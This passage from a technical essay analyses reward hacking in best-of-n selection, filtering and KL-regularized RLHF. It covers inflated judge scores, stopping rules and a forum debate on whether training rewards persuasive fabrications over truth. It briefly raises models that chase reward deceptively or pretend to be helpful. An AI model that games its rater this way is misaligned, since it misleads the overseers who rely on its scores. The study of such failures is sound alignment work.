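In the top 1%, the 9,900 ordinary texts have an average quality of 1.89. The 100 inflated texts average about 0, because their 10 extra points put practically all of them over the bar regardless of quality. The overall average is therefore 0.99 × 1.89, or 1.87. In the top 0.1%, the 900 ordinary texts average 2.40, so the overall average is 0.9 × 2.40, or 2.16. In the top 0.01%, the bar is at about 6.7 points, and only one accepted text in 100 is ordinary. Ordinary texts that clear this bar have an average quality of about 3.5, but they are so rare that the overall average is close to 0.

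As the bar rises, the average quality of accepted texts eventually falls, because the number of inflated texts stays the same while the number of ordinary ones shrinks. Each tenfold cut in the number of accepted texts makes the ordinary ones somewhat better but multiplies the inflated share by about ten. The average rises until the bar reaches roughly the top 0.12%, then falls quickly, although the scores of the accepted texts keep rising.

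Once nearly all the accepted texts are inflated, raising the bar starts to improve quality again. The inflated texts all have the same 10 extra points, so the ones with the highest scores are better than the rest. This agrees with Theorem 6, since a fixed bonus does not make the tail of the error heavy. But the user would have to keep only about one text in 3 million to get back to the earlier peak in quality. Most users would have good reason to stop at one text in a thousand, even though the theorem implies that quality eventually rises without limit.

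Best-of-n has the same turning point, but it is more gradual. Gui and colleagues prove that faults affecting only the top fraction δ of a judge's scores hardly change the result until n is around 1/δ. In the example, the chance that a batch contains an inflated text is about 1% for 100 draws, 10% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. Average quality peaks at about 2.1 near n = 1,000 and falls to about 1.1 at n = 10,000, so a user who tried every n up to 500 would see only improvement.

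Gui and colleagues saw the same thing in simulations with budgets of up to 512 draws. They drew the error from Student's t distribution, which is always heavy-tailed, though its tails get thinner as its degrees of freedom increase. With between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, quality began to fall within 512 draws at every correlation between score and quality they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually return to the base average.

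### Errors that depend on quality

Both theorems require the rating error to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say that this seems to be false in practice. For instance, a judge may be reliable about excellent texts and erratic about mediocre ones. Their counterexample shows that light tails and an average error of zero are not enough. Quality is standard normal, texts with quality between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the judge scores all other texts perfectly. An excellent text needs a quality of at least 6 to score 6 or more, and only about one text in a billion is that good. About one mediocre text in 500 reaches that score through error. As the bar rises, almost all the accepted texts are mediocre.

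The limit of the average quality in this example is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because a high bar still favours the better of the mediocre texts, whose quality is at most 1. Their point holds with either limit, since the average would grow without bound if the error were independent.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version for normally distributed errors whose spread depends on quality. As n grows, best-of-n increasingly selects texts from the quality level where the errors vary most. If that level is bad texts, a large enough n gives worse results than picking at random. In one of their simulations where such errors made quality fall as n grew, the judge's rank accuracy was still 0.83.

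When answers are simply right or wrong, the turning point has a convenient formula. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, assume that correct answers have normal scores with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and that wrong answers have normal scores with μw and σw. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n first improves and then gets worse. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

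n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations differ by 0.25, n* is about 3,000. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5 instead, n* is about 7. So a modest change in how erratically a judge scores wrong answers can reduce the safe number of draws from thousands to single digits.

### What real reward models look like

To look for heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia 1.4B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with high Starling scores found none that scored more than two or three points above an ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues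 take these results as evidence, but not proof, that the error is light-tailed. They suspect that the declines in quality that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022 came from error that depends on quality.

A sample of 16,000 texts could easily miss the kind of fault in the worked example. It would contain one or two inflated texts if they were one in 10,000, and probably none if they were one in a million. Light tails also don't rule out the dependent errors that Yano and colleagues describe. They used six highly ranked reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance, a combination that leads to a downturn.

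Actual downturns may be less common, at least with small numbers of draws. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using public data with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers with the top eighth of scores were at least as accurate as the answers overall. All six exceptions were on the programming benchmark MBPP+. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had dropped 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three other models, selection reduced accuracy from the second draw onwards, and for two of these, Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B, the loss was about 17 points. If this is the same Starling model that Kwa and colleagues examined, its light-tailed scores did not predict this loss. The study did not test more than 32 draws.

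### Finding the peak with labelled texts

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the best stopping point the hacking threshold. Beyond it, quality falls while the score and the KL divergence from the base distribution keep rising. For best-of-n, the threshold is a number of draws, so it acts like a bar on the score.

Gui and colleagues prove that as n grows, the average quality of best-of-n cannot change direction more often than the curve of average quality against score rank. If that underlying curve has a single peak, the best policy is to stop at the first decline. A stronger claim, that average quality changes direction at most once for any bounded measure of quality, would make the threshold easy to find, since the first peak would be the only one. But this claim seems too broad, because in the worked example best-of-n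 improves up to about 1,000 draws, gets worse until about 30,000, and then improves again.

A user can also keep n fixed and select less strictly. Soft best-of-n draws n texts and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ is zero, every draw is equally likely, and when λ is very large, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. With raw scores and λ = 1, a text scored 10 points too high would get about 22,000 times the weight it should. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this by converting scores to percentile ranks, so a text that leads by 10 points gets no more weight than one that leads narrowly.

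The HedgeTune algorithm finds the best λ or n from a sample of texts whose score and true quality are both known. For soft best-of-n, it finds the λ at which score and quality have zero covariance among the texts selected. While higher scores still go with better texts in that group, raising λ improves average quality. When they no longer do, λ is at the threshold. HedgeTune can also tune a third method, Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of texts and very closely approximates the target distribution of KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

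In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt with Pythia-1.4B and scored them with a reward model. They set true quality equal to the score, except among the top-scoring responses, where they made it fall as the score rose. Even when this affected only the top 5%, from around n = 50 soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n. In a more realistic test, they used a larger reward model, AlpacaRM, as the measure of true quality. They trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 of its preferences, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong, and used them to choose among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where quality rose and then fell, a well-chosen λ reached the peak and avoided the decline. Where selecting by the small model's scores only lowered quality, the best λ was zero, which means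 ignoring the scores.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend this idea by allowing a judge's weight to be negative. They tested it on multiple-choice science questions with images, using a simulated judge whose accuracy they could set and 200 questions with known answers for calibration. The best weight was negative when the judge was right less than about 40% of the time, which is roughly the rate for guessing. Such a judge is still useful because the answer it rates highest is probably wrong. A method like HedgeTune, which they describe as essentially a special case of theirs, can only ignore such a judge.

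Gui and colleagues use labelled answers more simply. On half of the data, they check whether the answers with the top eighth of scores are worse than average, and if so they cap n at a lower value. On the other half, this cap improved accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32 in the six combinations with a bad top eighth. A form of soft best-of-n did equally well there. Across all 65 combinations, capping n improved accuracy by less than one point, because most of them needed no cap.

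All three approaches depend on knowing the true quality of texts near the top of the scale. Users can determine this for school mathematics or for programs with thorough tests, but an expert may need several days to label one long proof. The labels also give no information about scores higher than those in the sample. In the worked example, a random sample of 1,000 labelled texts would probably include no inflated ones. Auditing accepted texts works better here too, because about 10% of those in the top 0.1% are inflated. At that threshold, average quality is still near its peak, and checking 30 accepted texts would find at least one inflated text about 96% of the time.

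### Working without quality labels

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that uses only the scores. After at least 32 draws, they fit two normal distributions to the scores and treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the lower group has the larger spread, they put the estimates into the formula for n* and stop once they have drawn that many. They tested the rule with RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model with frequent downturns. On problems where accuracy fell, the rule beat ordinary best-of-n and needed fewer draws, but it brought no improvement where accuracy kept rising. The rule needs no labels because it assumes that correct answers score higher on average. If a judge scores a common type of fake above the correct answers, the rule will treat the fakes as correct.

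Another approach is to distrust scores for unusual texts. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, April 2026) describes a pessimistic version of best-of-n that subtracts a penalty from each score before picking the highest. The method trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The network's error is small for responses like those it has seen and large for unfamiliar ones. The penalty is λ times this error, where λ now sets the strength of the penalty.

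Yu and colleagues generated up to 512 answers per question with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the penalty only on school math problems from GSM8K, but also tested it on the harder MATH-500 and on difficult reasoning tasks from BigBench-Hard.

| Test | Selection by | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Score | 79.3% | 71.5% |
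| GSM8K | Score minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| GSM8K | Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | Score | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Score minus penalty | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| MATH-500 | Penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | Score | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BigBench-Hard | Score minus penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| BigBench-Hard | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and also raised the peak. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model worked best, and picking the most familiar-looking answer was more accurate than picking the one the reward model scored highest. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model gave a very high score to an answer that was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty lowered that score. Answers in the expected format look familiar, and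 on these tests they may also be more likely to count as correct.

Training the penalty requires only prompts and ordinary responses, but choosing λ requires some information about the quality of responses. On GSM8K, the best results came from giving the penalty 60% to 80% of the total weight, but the right balance depends on how reliable the reward model is for the task. The penalty also treats an unusually good text the same as an unusual fake, and it does nothing about fakes that are common in the base distribution. It would help in the worked example only if the inflated texts looked unusual.

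### How much pressure the ratings can support

When the judge is a reward model, the right bar should also depend on how much rating data went into it. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a rule for this. They consider a reward model trained on M comparisons, each recording which of two responses is better, and a user who is willing to move K nats of KL divergence from the base distribution. If the quality of responses is normal with standard deviation σ, the average gain in quality is at most

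σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that would be possible answers to a given prompt.

The formula combines two limits. First, a distribution within K nats of the base can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K), even with a perfect judge. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the comparisons give no information about any others. So the user can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the expected maximum of m normal values grows only like σ√(2 log m). Once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, the comparisons cannot support further gains.

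Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow with log M. They also construct a set of comparisons that achieves a gain of the same form, but with roughly √M in place of M inside the logarithm. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so n can grow at a rate between √M and M. A user with ten times as many comparisons could therefore draw between about three and ten times as many texts. The added gain is small, however, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%.

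Their experiment used a reward model with 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the source of true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons between pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They then applied best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true quality that each small model reached. For the 0.6-billion-parameter models, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern also held when noise changed about a third of the comparison labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the responses that imitates KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

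The results clearly show that quality grows very slowly with more comparisons, but they are less clear about the exact law. A curve based on log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest model, and with noisy comparisons it fitted slightly better than √(log M). The experiment also measures the height of the peak using an n chosen with knowledge of the true quality. The advice about how K should grow comes from the theory, which assumes the reward model makes the best possible use of its data. With such a model, too much pressure stops helping but doesn't lower quality, so the theory explains why gains run out but not why quality declines.

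The rule needs no quality labels beyond the comparisons, but it assumes that their only errors are random. If raters share a bias towards assertive texts, more data won't remove it, and a user who raises the bar as the data grows will select more strongly for assertiveness.

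## Selecting for approval or training for it: which is milder

Best-of-1,000 requires a thousand generations for every text the user keeps. Training takes a lot of compute once, but afterwards the model needs only one generation to write an approved text. If training produced no more fakes than selection, users would have little reason to use selection. In one idealized case, the two methods produce exactly the same share of fakes.

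### When training and conditioning give the same distribution

KL-regularized reinforcement learning looks for the distribution q with the highest value of

(average reward under q) − β × KL(q, base),

where β is the price of moving away from the base distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best choice is

q*(text) = P(text) × exp(r(text) / β) / Z,

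where r is the reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, we can write out the divergence of any q from q*:

KL(q, q*) = KL(q, base) − (average reward under q) / β + log Z.

Multiplying by β and rearranging shows that the objective equals β log Z − β × KL(q, q*). The first term is the same for every q. The second is zero when q equals q* and negative otherwise, so q* is the only optimum.

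Now let β be 1 and let the reward be log P(approved | text). The exponential cancels the logarithm, leaving P(text) × P(approved | text) / Z, where Z is P(approved). By Bayes' rule, this is P(text | approved). Training that reaches this optimum therefore gives the same distribution as rejection sampling, with the same proportion of fakes.

A probability cannot exceed one, so this reward cannot exceed zero. The earlier limit therefore still holds, and no text becomes more than 1 / P(approved) times as likely as before. A raw score from a reward model has no such limit, because it multiplies a text's probability by exp(r / β) / Z, where r can be any number the reward model outputs.

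Training on a bounded score can also give different results from conditioning. Suppose the reward is the approval rate instead of its logarithm, and raters approve a fake solution 99% of the time and a real one 90%. Conditioning multiplies the odds of the fake against the real solution by 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1. Training on the approval rate multiplies them by exp(0.09 / β), which is about 2.5 if β is 0.1 and about 8,100 if β is 0.01.

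Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking people how likely a text is to have the desired property and using the logarithm of their answer as the reward. If that isn't possible, they recommend a bounded reward, which at least limits how far training can move the model. With rewards between 0 and 1, no text can become more than exp(1 / β) times as likely as before.

The equivalence is simplest when each text always gets the same yes-or-no verdict. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works through this case with a reward of 1 for approved texts and 0 for the rest. At the optimum, the probability of every approved text is multiplied by the same factor, so β changes the share of rejected texts but not the ratio of real solutions to fakes among the approved ones. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base distribution conditioned on approval.

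The same β can have very different effects on different models. For raters to approve 90% of outputs, β must be about 0.45 if they approve half of the base model's texts, 0.23 if they approve a tenth, and 0.11 if they approve one in 1,000.

Without a penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the texts with the highest reward, so if a single fake scores highest, the model produces only that fake. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward.

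### How far best-of-n moves the model

Best-of-n has its own limit on how much it can raise a text's probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability that it returns a given text, assuming that no two texts have the same score. Let F be the chance that one draw scores no higher than this text, and G the chance that it scores lower. Best-of-n returns the text when all n draws score no higher but not all of them score lower, which has probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ.

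This is at most n × (F − G), where F − G is the text's base probability. So best-of-n makes no text more than n times as likely, however high its score.

Beirami and colleagues also prove that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound, not an exact value. In their example, a model gives one of two equally likely answers. Best-of-n almost always picks the better answer once n is large, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely text, so the formula is nearly exact when every possible text is very improbable, which is usually the case for long texts.

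Coarse scores also reduce the divergence. Suppose the judge only says yes or no and approves one text in 1,000, and we break ties at random. With n = 1,000, about 63% of batches contain an approved text, and the divergence is 3.7 nats instead of the 5.9 that the formula gives.

The divergence is an average, so it doesn't limit how much more likely any single text can become. Suppose training moves half of a model's probability onto one fake that used to appear once in a million texts, and leaves the proportions of the other texts unchanged. The divergence is 6.2 nats, and the fake is now 500,000 times as likely. Conditioning on a verdict that one text in 500 receives gives the same divergence but makes no text more than 500 times as likely.

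### davidad's argument for filtering

In December 2022, researchers debated how much the equivalence matters in the comments on a post by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, meaning training against a reward model. Shlegeris wrote that it seemed no worse than prompting or filtering as a way of getting useful work from a model. The commenter davidad, the online name of the researcher David Dalrymple, disagreed in four steps:

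1. Raters make systematic mistakes. For example, they prefer an impressive, well-argued fabrication to "I don't know".
2. In human writing, the features that impress raters tend to occur together with real merits, such as consistency with known facts. A model that learns to predict human writing keeps some of this correlation.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the impressive features whether or not the merits accompany them, so it breaks the correlation.
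4. Filtering leaves the correlation intact, so the texts that pass are more likely to have the merits too.

Shlegeris accepted the first two steps and used the equivalence to question the other two. Training with a KL penalty produces the base distribution multiplied by an exponential factor, and he saw no general reason why this should break more correlations than best-of-n does. He was not fully satisfied with this answer because it depends on the penalty. He claimed that we need to know how scores and true value are jointly distributed before we can tell which method does worse at a given score. He later clarified that he did not mean the two methods produce identical models.

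davidad had not realised that OpenAI's training of InstructGPT included a penalty for moving away from the original model. Learning this made him only slightly more favourable to RLHF. A tiny penalty gives no protection and a huge one prevents the model from learning, so in his view developers have to trade usefulness against safety. He also expected the model to collapse onto a few outputs before the penalty had much effect.

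Lawrence Chan replied that conditioning has the first problem too, because demanding a high enough score causes it. For the second, he proposed increasing the penalty.

### Marks's model of truth and persuasion

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, offered a model in which davidad's third step holds. A language model has three parts. Part A tries to be both true and persuasive, part B only true, and part C only persuasive. Their outputs A, B and C are independent and normally distributed, and the weights wA, wB and wC, which add up to one, determine how much each part contributes:

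truth = wA × A + wB × B

persuasiveness = wA × A + wC × C

Raters see only persuasiveness. If we filter for texts with a certain persuasiveness, their average truth follows the ordinary regression line. Its slope is the covariance of truth and persuasiveness divided by the variance of persuasiveness. Only part A contributes to both, so the covariance is wA²σA², where σA is the standard deviation of A. The slope is therefore

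wA²σA² / (wA²σA² + wC²σC²) = 1 / (1 + (wCσC / wAσA)²).

This is positive whenever part A has any weight, so stricter filtering raises average truth. In Marks's model, training instead changes the weights, giving all the weight to A or C, whichever is more persuasive on average. If that is C, average truth falls to zero.

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, all standard deviations are 1, and A, B and C average 1, 1 and 2. The unfiltered model has an average truth of 0.7 and an average persuasiveness of 1.1, and the slope is 0.25 / 0.34, or about 0.74. Training moves all the weight to C, which gives an average persuasiveness of 2 and an average truth of 0. Filtered texts with a persuasiveness of 2 have an average truth of 0.7 + 0.74 × 0.9, or about 1.36.

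Training can also be the milder method in this model. If we swap the averages of A and C, part A is more persuasive, and training gives it all the weight. Truth and persuasiveness then both average 2, while filtered texts with a persuasiveness of 2 have an average truth of only 1.71. So which method is milder depends on whether honest or dishonest skill persuades raters more efficiently.

Filtering can also require too many samples to be practical. In the first example, about one text in 16 has a persuasiveness of at least 2. If C averages 5 instead of 2, the trained model's texts have an average persuasiveness of 5, and only about one unfiltered text in 7.5 million reaches that level.

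Paul Christiano, a co-author of the vault scenario, objected that the model in this example cannot represent the distribution that filtering produces. It can only divide a fixed amount of weight among three fixed parts, so truth and persuasion compete for it. Filtering avoids that limit by drawing many samples and keeping the best. He argued that, with a KL penalty, training and conditioning can differ only because of such a limit on the model.

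A simple calculation supports his view. Suppose the model can represent any distribution, and we train it on persuasiveness with a KL penalty of weight β. If persuasiveness and truth are jointly normal, the exponential factor shifts their averages and leaves their spread unchanged. Average persuasiveness rises by its variance divided by β, and average truth rises by its covariance with persuasiveness divided by β, so average truth moves along the same regression line as under filtering. In the first example, a β of about 0.38 brings average persuasiveness to 2 and average truth to 1.36, as filtering does.

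Marks replied that no combination of three fixed distributions could match the filtered one, so the sum of the weights was not the main restriction. He also doubted that real models would approximate the theoretical optimum very well. His greatest worry, which Christiano shared, was the assumption about how a model's abilities compete, because it leads directly to the conclusion that training sacrifices truthfulness while filtering improves it.

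Marks gave his example little weight, partly because real best-of-n also suffers from Goodhart effects that his model doesn't reproduce. But he thought it illustrated how training strengthens whatever causes high scores, while filtering responds only to what correlates with them.

### Outliers and broken correlations

Chan gave an example where training does worse than conditioning even if the model can represent any distribution. A model writes a million ordinary sentences with equal probability, and their rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 100. It can also write one adversarial sentence, with a reward of 100,000. If we condition on a reward above 99, about 10,000 ordinary sentences also pass, so the adversarial one appears about once in 10,000 outputs. Chan thought it would be very hard, perhaps impossible, to choose a KL penalty that improves the reward without making the model write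 the adversarial sentence over and over.

According to the formula for the optimum, β has to be about 22,000 to keep the adversarial sentence down to one output in 10,000. The ordinary sentences then have an average reward of 50.04, barely above the 50 they had without training. Conditioning raises their average to 99.5. If we lower β to about 7,200, the adversarial sentence makes up half of all outputs, and the ordinary ones still average only 50.1.

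The cause is that the score has no upper limit, a discrete version of the heavy-tailed error that ruins selection at very high thresholds. Chan noted that clipping the rewards would help. If we cap them at 100 and set β to 10, ordinary sentences average 90 and the adversarial one appears only once in 100,000 outputs. Best-of-n limits the damage without clipping because it uses only the order of the scores. With n = 100, the adversarial sentence appears about once in 10,000 outputs.

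Erik Jenner raised a different concern. Suppose the rating X and the quality Y are correlated normal variables. If we draw 1,000 pairs and keep the one with the highest X, its Y will probably be high too. We could instead change the distribution so that a single draw typically has an equally high X, but the effect on Y then depends on how we change it. If we raise only the average of X, Y doesn't improve.

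A KL penalty discourages that kind of change during training. Suppose X and Y each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The best of 1,000 draws has an average X of 3.24 and an average Y of 2.59. The smallest shift in the distribution that gives the same average X has a KL divergence of about 5.3 nats, and it also raises the average Y to 2.59. Moving X alone requires about 14.6 nats. The penalty therefore favours keeping the correlation, and more strongly the closer the correlation is to 1. Jenner was unsure what kind of change RLHF makes in practice, and Chan agreed that changing a model's parameters can break correlations in a way that conditioning cannot.

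### How hard each method pushes

Jenner also doubted that davidad's third and fourth steps could both hold at the same rating. Very strong filtering can also break the correlation between rating and quality, through extremal Goodhart. He suspected that filtering looks safer because nobody filters hard enough to please raters as much as a trained model does.

davidad expected extremal effects to be small. Some answers, he argued, are as useful as possible and also win as much approval as possible, so a high rating doesn't force usefulness down, although some useless answers win just as much approval. Jenner was less sure, since raters may prefer simple answers, and the simplest convincing answer may be false. Even if davidad is right about which answers exist, the share of fakes still depends on how common each kind is.

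Chan pointed out that reinforcement learning regularly produces sentences more than 30 nats away from the base distribution, meaning that the original model would write them less than once in 10 trillion attempts. Nobody will ever draw 10 trillion samples to pick the best one, and Chan added that selection that strong would not clearly be safe either. Jenner replied that training might still find a worse solution than selection of the same strength. Much of the practical safety of selection thus comes from the number of samples it requires, which stops users long before the scores become extreme.

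Rohin Shah saw one way conditioning could be worse than training. Training can change the mechanism that produces the text, so that high ratings become ordinary for the new model. Conditioning leaves the mechanism alone, so reaching the same ratings requires increasingly extreme outputs. This happens in the reversed version of Marks's example, where the trained model reached a persuasiveness of 2 through honest skill, while filtering depended on lucky draws. Shah thought it mostly unhelpful to separate causal from extremal Goodhart, but if they are separated, he expected conditioning to suffer more from the extremal kind.

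Chan also compared the guarantees of the two methods. Best-of-n approximates a quantilizer, which is optimal under a limit on expected harm. KL-regularized reinforcement learning is optimal against an opponent who can replace the measured reward with another that is close enough to it. That protects against small errors in the rating, but the error may be large when the output is a persuasive fake.

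### Training that stops short of the optimum

The equivalence describes the end point of ideal training, and real training may end somewhere else. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy model that writes three tokens, each of three possible kinds. The judge approves a sequence if the first and last tokens match. The model generates the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot represent the distribution that filtering would produce.

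The original model's outputs are approved about 35% of the time. At β = 0.2, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on a single sequence. Conditioning would have given about 49% to the six approved sequences to which the trained model gives little probability. Other settings of the same small model come much closer to the conditioned distribution, but the KL-regularized objective gives approval more weight than closeness when β is small.

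Dymetman expects similar behaviour from large models, though he doesn't prove it. If he is right, davidad's concern about collapse is justified. Filtering keeps approved texts in proportion to how common they were, while a collapsing model keeps the ones easiest for it to produce. If the easiest approved pattern is a confident tone with invented references, almost every output could be a fake, even if fakes were a minority of approved texts.

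*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves a more reassuring result about training on a yes-or-no reward without a KL penalty. If the family of models is convex and some regularity conditions hold, training still converges to the fully approved distribution closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent. Real networks may not satisfy these conditions. Each training step reweights texts that the model already writes, so the model isn't trained toward an outside target. The result partly answers a question left open by Christiano, who thought that without a penalty the comparison would depend on the details of gradient descent.

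Shenfeld and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty hardly reduced the model's other abilities, while ordinary fine-tuning on answers from other sources did. On the science questions, they also sampled answers from the model and trained it only on the correct ones. This behaved much like standard reinforcement learning, so repeated filtering may differ little from reinforcement learning in practice. But they rewarded correctness and measured forgetting, so their results don't show what happens when the judge approves fakes.

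Training can also move the model less than the formula predicts. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) reports a test that raised the reward for some formatting features and compared 18 runs at three values of β. Halving β increased the eventual response only about 1.4-fold, whereas the formula predicted it would double. The results fit a hidden penalty on top of β. In a second test, this penalty appeared after an increase in reward but not after a cut, so developers cannot rely on it.

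A model trained for approval may behave differently outside training, even if its outputs during training match those of a model conditioned on approval. Hubinger and colleagues' "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF produces a model that still predicts text, only under a condition. The alternative is a model that pursues reward for itself, perhaps deceptively. They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and think a KL penalty or continued training on ordinary text would make it more likely to hold.

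Good ratings alone don't show which condition the model has learned. Text by a helpful AI and text by an AI pretending to be helpful may earn the same reward.

### Asking for a high but ordinary score

A model trained on texts labelled with their scores lets the user ask for a particular score, whereas reinforcement learning pushes towards the highest score, even if a text can reach it only by exploiting the raters' biases. A user who asks for a score that good human work regularly receives should get text typical of that score, most of which probably received it on merit. Hubinger and colleagues call this using the model as a quantilizer. Conditioning in this way also preserves variety, which helps a user who wants to compare several candidates.

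In Chan's example, conditioning on a reward between 99 and 100 excludes the adversarial sentence, while conditioning on any reward above 99 lets it in. Asking for an exact score also helps in the earlier example, where one text in 10,000 has an inflated score. The best possible minimum score gave an average quality of about 2.2, but asking for exactly 5 gives 2.5 and asking for exactly 6 gives 2.9, because inflated texts usually score much higher.

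The advantage fades as the requested score becomes extreme, because the problem lies in the highest-scoring texts, whichever method is used. At a score of exactly 7, average quality in this example drops to 0.06, since about 69% of texts with that score are inflated. In Chan's example, requesting any reward above 100 leaves only the adversarial sentence.

Asking for a particular score also requires the model to learn what texts look like at every score, which is harder than learning to write one kind of text well. The model sees few examples of the rare high scores. Hubinger and colleagues consider the method more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning if a user asks for a score far above any in the training data. Asking for an ordinary good score will not remove a common kind of fake that receives such scores.

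### Repeated filtering

One round of filtering weights each text by P(approved | text). If a developer trains the model on the approved texts and then filters its new outputs with fresh verdicts, the weight is multiplied by the same factor again. After k rounds, assuming the model learns each distribution exactly, the weight is P(approved | text)^k. The resulting distribution is also the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning with log P(approved | text) as the reward and β = 1/k. Fifty rounds of filtering are therefore equivalent to training with a KL penalty of β = 1/50, compared with β = 1 for a single round.

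In the earlier example, raters approve a fake 99% of the time and a real solution 90% of the time, so each round multiplies the odds of a fake by 1.1. If such fakes start as 1% of a model's texts and the rest are real solutions, the fakes' share grows as follows.

| Rounds | Gain of a fake relative to a real solution | Fakes among the model's texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
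| 10 | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| 25 | 10.8 | 9.9% |
| 50 | 117 | 54% |
| 100 | 13,781 | 99.3% |

Over the first 50 rounds, the approval rate rises from about 90% to 95%, while most of the real solutions disappear. A developer who watches only the approval rate would see steady improvement.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this kind of growth with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In each step, the average level of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and the selection weight. In our example, the first round adds only 0.1 percentage points to the share of fakes, but a round that starts with equal numbers of fakes and real solutions adds 2.4. The problem is therefore hardest to notice in the early rounds, when it is safest to stop.

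People already filter and retrain image generators in this way, sometimes without planning to. A service shows several images, users pick their favourites, and those end up in the training data of later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with many images to choose from, t rounds of filtering and retraining are equivalent to KL-regularized reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. The model converges on the images with the highest reward and loses its variety.

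If each choice is among K images, one round can make an image at most K times as likely. This limit slows the process but doesn't stop it, because ten rounds with four images per choice still allow about a millionfold increase. Best-of-n also compounds, so five rounds of best-of-10 are equivalent to a single round of best-of-100,000.

Repeating the selection has an effect only if verdicts vary between readings or the threshold rises with the model, for instance when the developer keeps the top tenth of each new batch. If each text always gets the same verdict and the threshold is fixed, everything that passed once will pass again.

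Mixing in original data also slows the growth of fakes. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with this mixing, the average reward can still improve while the model stays within a bounded distance of the original distribution. In our example, if half of each round's training texts come from the original distribution, the share of fakes settles at about 1.1%. If only 5% do, it settles at about 46%. The share rises sharply once original data falls below about a tenth of the mix, because without it the ratio of fakes to real solutions grows by 10% each round.

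### Conditions for each answer

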